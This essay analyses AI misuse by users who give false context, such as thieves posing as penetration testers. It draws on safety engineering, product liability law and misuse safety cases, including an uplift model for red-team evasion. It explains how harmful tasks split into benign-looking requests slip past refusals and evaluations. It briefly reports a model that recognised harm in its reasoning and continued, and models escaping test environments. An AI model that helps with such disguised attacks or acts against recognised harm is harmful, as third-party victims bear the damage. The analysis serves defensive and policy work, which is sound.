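Engineers knew long before chatbots that meeting requirements does not guarantee safety. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft. As it descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early and the lander crashed. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, but the designers had not allowed for how the two would interact.

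Leveson defines failure as the inability of a component to perform its intended function, which comes from the requirements. Without requirements, any behaviour is acceptable and nothing can fail, so a developer could keep a failure-free record by specifying very little. A whole system can also be both reliable and dangerous, like a chemical plant that makes its product for years while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

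Another of her cases is closer to false context. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge after sailing with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, so this accident did include a human failure. But the captain couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them, so he could only assume that someone had closed them. A model that believes a plausible tester is in much the same position. However clever it is, it still needs some link to the facts, just as the captain needed a light.

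However, nobody was trying to deceive the captain. If there had been a saboteur, they could have wired the light to show that the doors were closed, and the shipowner would have needed to protect the light too.

Leveson's negative result still holds when a user means harm, since conformance doesn't guarantee safety even when nobody does. Her remedy of finding hazardous interactions and designing them out works less well against misuse. A user whose false story stops working will try a different one, whereas the lander's accident will not happen again by another route once engineers correct the software.

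This difference undermines ordinary test statistics. Suppose there are 10,000 possible false stories and ten of them get past the safeguards. Testing with stories picked at random gives a failure rate of 0.1%. An adversary who tries them in random order, without repeating any, needs about 900 attempts on average to find one that works. The adversary can then reuse that story, and the safeguards' failure rate against them rises to close to 100%. But 900 attempts also leave a record, so a developer that watches for repeated tries has a chance to catch the adversary that it wouldn't have with any single request.

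### Deliberate abuse in a road-vehicle standard

Carmakers have a standard for hazards that occur without a malfunction, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It complements ISO 26262, an older standard on faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, which relies on the assumption that the car's intended behavior is safe. ISO 21448 doesn't rely on that assumption. It covers performance limits, such as a system's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly, and what it calls insufficiencies of specification. For example, a cruise control might not keep a safe distance from the car in front because its designers specified the distance incompletely. Under this standard, a cruise control that worked as designed may still be hazardous.

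The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO defines misuse as use in a way that the manufacturer did not intend, and excludes use with the intention to cause harm. Its examples include a driver who falls asleep while a hands-free system steers, and one who switches on a highway function in a city. In AI safety, "misuse" usually means use that is intended to cause harm, so it would be a mistake for a safety case to cite the standard as a precedent for making AI developers answer for lying users.

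The standard's scope also excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse, its term for "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". *Road vehicles*, the version of the final draft from the Danish standards body DS, gives the example of a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool the system that checks for hands on the wheel. The standard therefore does not cover this physical version of false context.

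This exclusion has become broader. The standard's predecessor (ISO, 2019) limited feature abuse to intentional alteration of the system's operation. The 2022 wording covers any deliberate action that clearly violates the intended use, and ISO's July 2026 working draft of the next edition keeps that wording.

A hazard left out of one standard may still be someone's responsibility. ISO assigns attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to a separate cybersecurity standard, but its overview of hazards lists no standard for feature abuse. The substitute hand therefore isn't clearly covered, unless an easily fooled sensor counts as a security vulnerability. An AI company could have the same gap if the people who test for malfunctions find none, the security team finds no break-in, and neither group thinks it is responsible for dealing with a user who lies.

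The exclusion may also suit cars better than AI services. A driver who uses a substitute hand is in the car and shares the danger, while a thief who lies to a model is in no danger from the answer and can use the same lie against many victims in a day.

Road vehicles also differ from general assistants in their context of use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use, with work on frontier AI, which typically considers factors beyond any specific application. For a self-driving car, the context includes road layout, speed limits and weather. The developer of a general assistant can't list every context in this way, which supports the defence up to a point. But the developer can narrow the contexts, for example by offering penetration testing only in a product for vetted defenders.

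The order of work in ISO 21448 is the part most worth borrowing. The carmaker specifies the function, identifies hazards, sets acceptance criteria for the residual risk, evaluates known and unknown scenarios, decides on release and then monitors the vehicles in use. A carmaker can derive a reasonable accident rate from traffic statistics. When adversaries adapt, past rates are less reliable, and monitoring after release matters more.

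### A test for the defence

A developer can coherently defend a system that worked as designed and still did harm if it met four conditions beforehand:

1. It had stated which uses it permitted.
2. It had estimated how much people would misuse that permission.
3. It had compared its rules with workable alternatives.
4. Someone accountable had accepted the harm that would remain.

The developer must write down the model's intended behavior before the incident, so that it can't adjust the statement afterwards. The statement must also be precise enough that an answer could fail to match it. "The model should be helpful and avoid harm" is too vague, because almost any answer fits it. A more precise statement would be "The model may help users who plausibly say that they have the owner's consent to test a network, and need not ask for proof." Publishing the exact wording might help people lie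 to the model, in which case the developer could give a dated copy to an outside auditor.

The estimate will usually be a range because this kind of misuse is hard to count. An outsider should check it, since insiders have an incentive not to look for misuse.

The comparison should include more options than answering everyone and refusing everyone. Suppose 10,000 people ask for help with penetration tests and ten of them are impostors. Helping an honest user does 1 unit of good, and helping an impostor does 300 units of harm. Answering everyone brings a net benefit of 6,990 units, so the developer can truthfully say that refusing everyone would be worse. Now suppose that asking for proof of the owner's consent would stop eight of the impostors and turn away 500 honest users. Leaving aside the effort of checking, the net benefit rises to 8,890 units, so answering everyone was better than refusing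 everyone but still not good enough. The result also depends on the estimated number of impostors. With 40 instead of ten, answering everyone does more harm than good.

Engineers can't settle the last condition alone. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) call the question of how much risk is acceptable "trans-scientific", borrowing Alvin Weinberg's term. Technical evidence can inform the answer, but the question is also moral and political. However a developer sets that level, the person who accepts the remaining harm should be able to stop the release and should have to answer for the decision later, so an unsigned line in a model card saying that some risk remains is not enough.

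A developer's decision to accept a risk also does not bind anyone else. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, so the dispute was not about misuse without model failure. The company replied that the technique had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The government had evidently not accepted the risk that Anthropic had. Future victims of a lying user have even less say, which is a reason to include someone from outside the company in the decision.

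A developer that meets all four conditions can say that it foresaw this kind of harm and had grounds for thinking its rules better than the alternatives, and it can name who made the decision. It may still owe the victims something, as the tunnelling firm owes its neighbours. The defence also depends on the developer's estimates staying accurate. If monitoring finds 40 impostors where the developer expected ten, the developer has to redo the comparison and can't use the old estimate to excuse later harm.

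## How the law treats misuse a developer could foresee

Someone robbed with a model's help can sue its developer, even if the developer chose the model's rules carefully. In the United States, the victim would probably rely on state product liability law, which makes sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. Proof that the product worked as designed is not a complete defense, because a court can find the design itself defective.

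### Three kinds of defect

Many American courts draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law textbook, reprints its definitions:

- A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care.
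- It has a design defect when a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm, and the maker's failure to adopt it left the product not reasonably safe.
- It has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk, and their absence left the product not reasonably safe.

*Ford v. Ledesma* (2007), which the same chapter excerpts, depended on the difference between a manufacturing defect and a design defect. A man blamed a crash on his new truck's rear axle coming loose, and a jury awarded him about $215,000. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the judge had not asked the jurors whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications. Without that question, they might have found Ford liable for the truck's design, which in Texas requires proof of a safer alternative.

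A developer can answer a claim of a manufacturing defect by showing that its model followed the specification, but that does not answer a claim that the design was defective. Cases in which a user deceives the model raise the design question. Model failures look more like manufacturing defects because the answer departs from the developer's rules. But a bad bolt may affect only one truck, whereas every customer gets the same trained model, so a court might treat the model's tendency to break the rules as a design flaw too.

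States also disagree about what a plaintiff must prove. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court declined to adopt the Restatement (Third) on this point in *Tincher v. Omega Flex*. In Minnesota, a plaintiff in a design case can make an initial case without proving that there was a feasible alternative, according to Steenson's *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (1998). In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. California's rule matters here because several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters there.

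All this assumes that an AI model is a product, which is not settled. The Restatement's definition centres on tangible goods. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether the app was defective.

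### When misuse is a defence

American courts generally expect a reasonable design to deal with the risk of misuse the maker could foresee, but not with every conceivable abuse. A chair maker, for example, should expect people to stand on the seat but need not expect somebody to balance on the backrest. Misuse can also affect whether a court finds that a defect caused the harm and how it divides responsibility.

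Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse is a complete defence only if the maker shows that the misuse was so "highly extraordinary" that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm.

A thief who pretends to be a penetration tester is not extraordinary. Anthropic's constitution warns about such claims, and the company has published accounts of attackers who made them. A victim's lawyer would quote both. Publishing them is good safety practice, but it makes it hard for the company to argue that the next such lie was unforeseeable.

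A manufacturer may not be liable for foreseeable misuse when that misuse is a serious crime. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, the building's owner sued the makers of fertiliser used in the bomb, arguing that they could have sold a version that was harder to turn into an explosive. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999) and attributed the damage to the bombers' acts. But in *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003), a federal judge refused to dismiss claims that Boeing should have designed more secure cockpit doors. He thought Boeing could have foreseen the danger of intruders taking over a cockpit.

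Neither case is a close match for a hosted model. The fertiliser makers no longer controlled their product when the bombers altered it, whereas a hosted model runs on computers the developer controls while it carries out the theft. The cockpit door case is closer in one respect, because the plaintiffs wanted a change to the product itself. But a stricter model can hinder honest users far more than a stronger door does.

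OpenAI has raised misuse as a defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California case. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over his use of ChatGPT. Their claims included design defect, failure to warn and negligence. In its answer, filed that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse and to unauthorised, unintended or unforeseeable use. It cited its terms of use, which forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to bypass its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI programmed it to act, in effect arguing that the system had worked as designed.

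OpenAI's answer is a pleading, and no court had ruled on the misuse defence when the company filed it. There may have been later rulings or a settlement, so it is worth checking the docket before citing the case in a safety document.

*Raine* also differs from the thief's case because OpenAI alleges misuse by the person who died. A company robbed by a thief who used a model never agreed to the developer's terms and did nothing wrong. The thief's breach of those terms may give the developer a claim against the thief, but it is a weak defense against the victim's claim. Jurors could still assign most of the responsibility to the thief, which in some states would reduce the damages the developer owes.

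### The robbed company's claim

Suppose the company in the opening example sues the developer. The model helped the thief because its rules allowed it to accept a user's plausible claim to have the owner's consent.

A manufacturing defect claim fails if the model and its safeguards met their specifications. A failure-to-warn claim is also weak, because telling the thief that unauthorised hacking is illegal would have changed nothing, and the company wasn't a user who could have read a warning. That claim may be stronger if the developer notices the attack while it is under way and can identify the target. The Restatement recognises a duty to warn after a sale under certain conditions, one of which is that the seller can identify the people at risk.

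The company could still challenge the design by arguing that the developer should have asked for proof of the owner's consent. In the earlier example, such a check stopped eight of ten impostors and turned away 500 of 9,990 honest users. A court would weigh the impostors stopped against the honest users turned away, and would also consider the severity of the harm and the cost of running the check. The developer would have difficulty calling identity checks impractical, because OpenAI and Anthropic already run trusted access programs for security work.

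Even if nobody in the industry ran such checks, a developer could still be negligent, because negligence depends on whether it took reasonable care. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in which a court found that a tugboat operator had breached its duty by not having a working radio receiver, although going without one was common practice. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. They argue that voluntary standards such as NIST's risk framework may already carry legal weight, because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice.

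The company must also show that the better design would more likely than not have prevented its own loss, which is the standard of proof in a civil case. If the check stops eight impostors in ten, and nothing sets this thief apart from the others, the chance that it would have stopped him is 80%, which is enough. If it stops only three in ten, the company would need more evidence.

The developer could then argue that the thief would have done the same damage with another model. Whether that is true depends on how much uplift the model gave this particular thief, which may be far more or less than its average uplift across a population. The developer's logs might help the victim answer this argument, for instance if they showed the thief struggling with a step until the model solved it.

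Whether a developer is liable may depend first on the kind of loss. The Restatement covers harm to people and property, and American courts often deny tort compensation for purely financial losses. A patient injured when an attack shuts down hospital equipment would have a better claim than a firm whose customer list leaked, even if both attackers got the same help from the model.

No American court appears to have decided whether a model is defective because it believed a liar.

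### Toolmakers and criminal customers

A victim might instead sue the developer for assisting the crime. The Supreme Court has made such claims difficult to win in three recent decisions, each in a different area of law.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of a victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal law that makes people liable for terrorism if they aid and abet it "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The relatives alleged that the companies knew the group used their services to recruit and raise money, and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that the companies were liable only if they had taken a conscious, culpable part in the attack, and that general awareness of bad users was not enough. The companies had treated the group like any other user,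 at arm's length and mostly passively.

The Court left room for liability in other cases. It weighed knowledge and assistance together, so a defendant who gives more direct help may be liable with less evidence of intent. It also allowed that selling especially dangerous goods to a terrorist group might count as aiding an attack.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of helping dealers who sold to traffickers. A federal statute protects the makers from most lawsuits over the criminal use of guns, and the Court held that it barred this one (Just Security, *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*). To overcome that protection, Mexico had to show that the makers had aided specific violations of the law. Justice Kagan wrote that Mexico had not identified the guilty dealers and had complained about industry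 practices that were lawful on their own (Howe, 2025, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*). Continuing to supply the trade while knowing that some dealers break the law did not amount to joining in their crimes.

In the copyright case *Cox v. Sony* (2026), music companies had sent the internet provider Cox many notices that its subscribers were sharing songs illegally, and they argued that Cox was liable because it kept serving repeat offenders. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the Court's rule that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". To prove this, the copyright owner must show that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored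 to it. Continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing was not enough to make Cox liable. All the justices agreed on the outcome, but AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor, in a separate opinion, would have kept other grounds for holding providers liable.

A developer that merely knows that one security request in 1,000 comes from a liar is in a strong position under all three decisions, because it doesn't want the liar to succeed and it offers the same service to honest testers. Its position would be weaker if it identified an account as criminal and kept serving it, although *Cox* suggests that even then it would not always be liable.

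One weakness in the comparison is that a model can do more of the work than Twitter, which hosted the group's posts, or Cox, which carried data. Anthropic estimates that the model did most of the tactical work in GTG-1002. *Taamneh* treated that kind of direct assistance as more serious, but the company still lacked knowledge of the misuse. A victim might argue that the model's knowledge counts as the company's. In some of the dating-app conversations, the model's reasoning identified the harm and the model continued anyway. An employee who did that could expose an employer to liability. No court appears to have decided whether a model can know something on its developer's behalf.

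These decisions also don't defeat a product liability claim, because they concern taking part in someone else's wrongdoing, which normally requires actual knowledge or intent. A design defect claim requires only that the risk was foreseeable. A developer that avoids investigating its users may therefore weaken a claim that it assisted them without weakening a claim that it should have foreseen what they would do. A federal statute also protects gun makers from many claims over criminal misuse, but no comparable statute protects AI developers.

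Kierans and colleagues go further, arguing that AI companies should remain responsible when others misuse their systems. They point out that nuclear plant operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if security was inadequate. Their argument is better read as a proposal than as a description of current law. Nuclear liability in the United States has its own statute, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which also caps what operators pay.

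### The European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. Models marketed before then stay under the 1985 directive, though a substantial later modification can bring them under the new one. The new directive explicitly counts software as a product, and its explanatory recitals include AI systems and software that customers use over a network.

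Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including "reasonably foreseeable use". One recital extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as that caused by a machine operator's loss of concentration or by the behaviour of children. A developer could argue that a thief's lie is nothing like these examples. The victim could reply that, however the thief's conduct is classified, the public is entitled to expect some check before a model helps break into a network. No court has yet had the chance to apply the new test.

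If the product is defective, the thief's guilt protects the developer less than it might in America. Article 13 bars courts from reducing the developer's liability to the victim on the ground that a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The developer could still try to recover the compensation from the thief.

But the directive covers a narrow range of losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, or destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes, so the robbed company has no claim. A person might have a claim if the thief destroyed their family photographs, but not if the thief only copied their tax records, since neither a breach of privacy nor a purely financial loss is enough. Victims without a claim under the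 directive have to rely on national law. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025.

Article 3 of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of an AI system outside its intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Unlike the carmakers' standard, the definition has no exception for bad intent, so it could cover a predictable lie.

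The Act's duties on foreseeable misuse, however, apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. Article 9 requires providers of those systems to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse as part of their risk management. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk rules, so a provider should check which date applies to its system. The chapter on general-purpose models doesn't use the phrase, and its definition refers to AI systems, which the Act treats separately from models. A company that supplies only a general-purpose model therefore doesn't have this duty, but it would if it built the model into its own high-risk system.

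Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a different but overlapping duty. Article 55 requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's use. As Kierans and colleagues explain, this category depends more on a model's capabilities than on its application, and the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A recital on systemic risk mentions intentional misuse and offensive cyber capabilities. A provider could hardly leave users who lie out of such an assessment, but the risk has to be large in scale, so a weakness that let thousands of thieves rob companies might qualify, while helping one thief rob one company would not.

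A breach of the AI Act can also help a victim sue. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a product was defective if it did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. It is also unclear whether the Act's duties on general-purpose models count as such requirements.

### Proposals in Congress

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the US House, would make developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties", according to the summary by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The victim of a thief who uses a model is a third party, but it is unclear from the summary whose intention determines whether an action is "unintended".

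If the intent that matters is the user's, the provision would cover a model that attacks a network when nobody asked it to, but it would not cover the thief's case, because he got what he wanted. If the intent that matters is the developer's, the victim has a better argument, because the developer never meant its model to rob anyone. The developer could reply that it did intend the model to run penetration tests for users who plausibly appeared to be testers, and that the model did so. The outcome would then depend on whether a court described the action as "running a test" or as "attacking a company without its consent".

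The sponsors seem to have been thinking mainly of models that act on their own. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains of companies whose "own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". This suggests the draft's liability rule is more likely to cover such cases than those in which a person lies to misuse a model's intended capabilities. The rule may also not cover advice, since a model that only explains how to do something may not have taken an "action". Clearer drafting could settle both points.

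Other proposals would fit the liar's case better. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft, would impose a duty of care on developers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). That duty would not depend on whether the model's action was intended. The AI LEAD Act, which Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) criticises as a setback for American AI, would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. That would remove the doubt about whether product law applies, but a victim would still have to show what reasonable care required. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Law360's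 *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* covers a Senate discussion in which members of both parties wanted both makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models.

Hashim and colleagues note that neither the SAFE AI Act nor the two rival frontier AI bills would override stronger state laws. If Congress passed one of them, a developer would still have to prepare for a design-defect claim under state law.

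## Building a safety case when no safeguard has to be broken

A developer that expects to defend its design to a court, a regulator or its own board needs to argue that the remaining harm is small enough. For misuse, developers usually argue that their safeguards are hard to get past. That is a reasonable argument about jailbreaks, but an attacker whose requests look like ordinary work doesn't have to get past any safeguards. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues is detailed enough to show where the argument fails for such an attacker and how much this changes the estimated harm.

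### The example case

The case concerns a hypothetical assistant that could, without safeguards, help people cause large-scale harm. Its developer claims that, with safeguards, the assistant doesn't raise expected harm above a threshold, which the case takes as given. Three claims support this:

- The assistant can push harm above the threshold in only one way, by helping novices along one known pathway.
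- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, harm through that pathway stays below the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

Most of the evidence is about whether harm through the pathway stays low. The developer pays a red team to try to get round the safeguards as an attacker would. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests meant to represent what a novice would need, and the red team tries to get the assistant to supply the information. Members can word things however they like, split a request into parts and start with the easiest requests. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unrestricted model gives. The results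 produce an evasion curve for each member, which plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.

The developer measures the effect of account bans separately, since constant bans would waste the red team's time. Instead of banning team members, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. It sets the size of the penalty using results from a second red team, which tries to get new accounts past the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them.

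Several choices make the estimate more cautious. Red-team members have at least the resources of a novice, earn money for succeeding and own no shares in the company. The people who build the safeguards don't see the test requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to them.

### From evasion time to expected harm

An uplift model converts the evasion curves into expected harm per year:

U = R(post) − R(none)

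R(post) is the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant available, and R(none) is the expected harm with no assistant. Each is the number of attempts a year, a, times the damage per success, D, times the average chance of success:

R(post) = aD ∫ p(post, t) f(t) dt

R(none) = aD ∫ p(none, t) f(t) dt

Here p is the probability that an attempt succeeds after t days of work, and f(t) is the distribution of how long attackers keep trying.

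The published formula for R(none) is different. Clymer and colleagues use the success curve for the unrestricted model, although their definitions require the curve for no AI. This is probably a slip, because their description in words is correct. But a developer that copied the printed formula would calculate zero uplift for a model with no safeguards and negative uplift for a model with them.

Evasion time enters through one more equation:

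p(post, r/Q + E(r)) = p(unrestricted, r/Q)

Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per day, so someone using the unrestricted model makes r requests in r/Q days. Someone using the safeguarded assistant needs the same r requests to get equally far, plus E(r) days to evade safeguards. In this mathematical model, safeguards reduce harm only by slowing attackers down, so that fewer succeed before giving up.

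Safeguards can also weaken after release, when many more people are trying to get around them, so the red team keeps testing. If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they check it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request, suddenly appears. With their example settings, attackers still have so much work to do that risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough.

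### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any real threat. Suppose there are 50 attempts a year, each lasting 100 days, and each success does $20 million of damage. After t days, the chance of success is t/1000 with the unrestricted model and t/5000 without AI. Attackers make 10 requests a day, and evading the safeguards takes 0.4 days per request.

With the unrestricted model, an attempt has a 10% chance of success, so expected harm is 50 × $20 million × 0.1, or $100 million a year. Without AI, the chance is 2% and the expected harm is $20 million a year, so the unrestricted model's uplift is $80 million a year.

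If every request needs evasion, each takes 0.1 days of ordinary work plus 0.4 days of evasion. The attacker completes 200 requests in 100 days, as many as a user of the unrestricted model completes in 20 days. The chance of success is 20/1000, or 2%, the same as without AI, so uplift is zero.

Suppose four in five of the attacker's requests pass as ordinary work. The attacker doesn't need to evade any safeguards for those, so the average evasion time falls from 0.4 to 0.08 days per request. The attacker completes about 556 requests, and uplift rises to about $35.6 million.

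| Situation | Days per request | Requests in 100 days | Chance of success | Expected harm per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 2% | $20 million | – |
| Unrestricted model | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10% | $100 million | $80 million |
| Every request needs evasion | 0.5 | 200 | 2% | $20 million | $0 |
| Four in five pass as ordinary | 0.18 on average | about 556 | about 5.6% | $55.6 million | $35.6 million |

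The safeguards are no weaker when uplift is $35.6 million than when it is zero. An attacker still loses 0.4 days on every request that the assistant would refuse. The difference is that the assistant would refuse far fewer of the requests the attacker needs. (The misprinted formula would put this uplift at minus $44.4 million, as if the assistant prevented harm.)

Stronger refusals may not help either. According to the evasion equation, the developer could bring uplift back to zero by making evasion five times slower, at two days per request. But an attacker could instead do the fifth of the work that the model refuses without AI. If the help from AI is spread evenly over the project, the work behind one request takes half a day without AI, the same as it takes now with evasion. Uplift would then stay at $35.6 million however good the refusals became. The equation doesn't account for this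 because it assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unrestricted model.

### Which claims fail

The first claim to fail is that the test requests represent what attackers ask for. Clymer and colleagues saw part of this problem. They note in an appendix that a benign request can draw the same answer as a harmful one, and say that the red team's freedom to submit any query "somewhat" covers this. That freedom does cover false context, because if a red-team member poses as a penetration tester and gets a forbidden answer in two minutes, the evasion curve records two minutes.

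The red team's freedom doesn't help with requests missing from the test set. Experts asked to write harmful requests will tend to write ones that look harmful. They might not think of the price quotes and tender documents that made up most of the Moscow procurement case. If the set contains only the one-fifth of requests that the assistant refuses, the red team will correctly measure 0.4 days per request. The developer will then wrongly apply that figure to the whole project and report an uplift of zero.

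Clymer and colleagues recommend covering every stage of the pathway, in the proportions a malicious actor would produce. Those proportions are hard to know, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the full set of harmful intents as unknowable in advance. For threats with many routes to harm, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to benign uses, reasoning that an attacker who can't get help with those can't get help with the rest. This works poorly for dual-use services because the developer has often chosen to allow the tasks closest to benign uses. The red team would succeed at these immediately, which would only confirm that the service works as intended.

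Wording also has a large effect in experiments. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), researchers broke harmful tasks into steps. Describing the steps in benign rather than openly malicious terms raised the models' average score for actionable help by 0.86 points. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 1.25 to 2.03. The system-level jailbreaks in the same study had no clear effect, although the researchers warn that more sophisticated ones might. A red team that tried only those jailbreaks would have underestimated how easily the models could be misused.

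Developers' published results can have the same gap. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the tests concern disallowed help. In the worked example, the improvement would make it harder to get answers to the fifth of requests that were refused, but would not affect the other four-fifths.

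Several other claims in the case also weaken:

- **Only novices matter.** Anthropic believes that a state sponsored GTG-1002, and two of its biology cases involved experts. An expert is also better at working out which ordinary pieces of help add up to a harmful project.
- **The red team is more capable than the attackers.** The developer hires contractors for their skill at evading safeguards. An attacker who never meets a safeguard needs a different skill, which is planning the project, and a good jailbreaker may know little about that.
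- **The cost of bans is a cautious estimate.** The example developer bans accounts that repeatedly make suspicious requests. If the requests aren't suspicious, the expected cost of bans is close to zero.
- **One month is soon enough.** The rule depends on a warning that evasion has become easier. If attackers don't need evasion, harm can grow without any such warning, for instance because more of them start using the assistant. And there may be no hole to patch when the developer does find out.

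Developers can correctly claim that the safeguards will stay in place and that the model behaves the same in tests as in use, but these claims don't help much against this kind of attacker.

### Inability arguments and the December 2026 test

Shah and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, describe two forms of misuse safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model has the capability but argues that mitigations such as refusals, monitoring and access restrictions keep the risk low enough. Red teaming supplies much of the evidence for a control case. Shah and colleagues write that red teaming can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk. The uplift model is one attempt to relate the two.

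Inability is the simpler argument, and it doesn't require judging the user's intent. If a model can't plan a working attack, it doesn't matter who is asking or what story they tell. Arguing that the model is trustworthy doesn't provide the same protection, because a user can still deceive even a thoroughly well-behaved model.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyber offence. The developer picks the least demanding ways the model could add to harm, specifying a type of attacker, a method and a target for each. The developer then turns these into test tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises (hacking puzzles with a hidden item). If the model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice on the easiest tasks, the developer argues that it can't help with harder attacks either. The developer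 must also list reasons the argument could be wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, helped write *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*. The paper warns that confidence in such arguments should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. A small mistake about what the tests measure, or about where the threshold belongs, can reverse the conclusion if a model scores close to the threshold, but not if it scores far below.

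For cyber offence, the argument can no longer be used for the best models. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the forthcoming Astra model had reached this level. The following month Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A developer might have tried to base a limited inability claim on the absence of such attacks.

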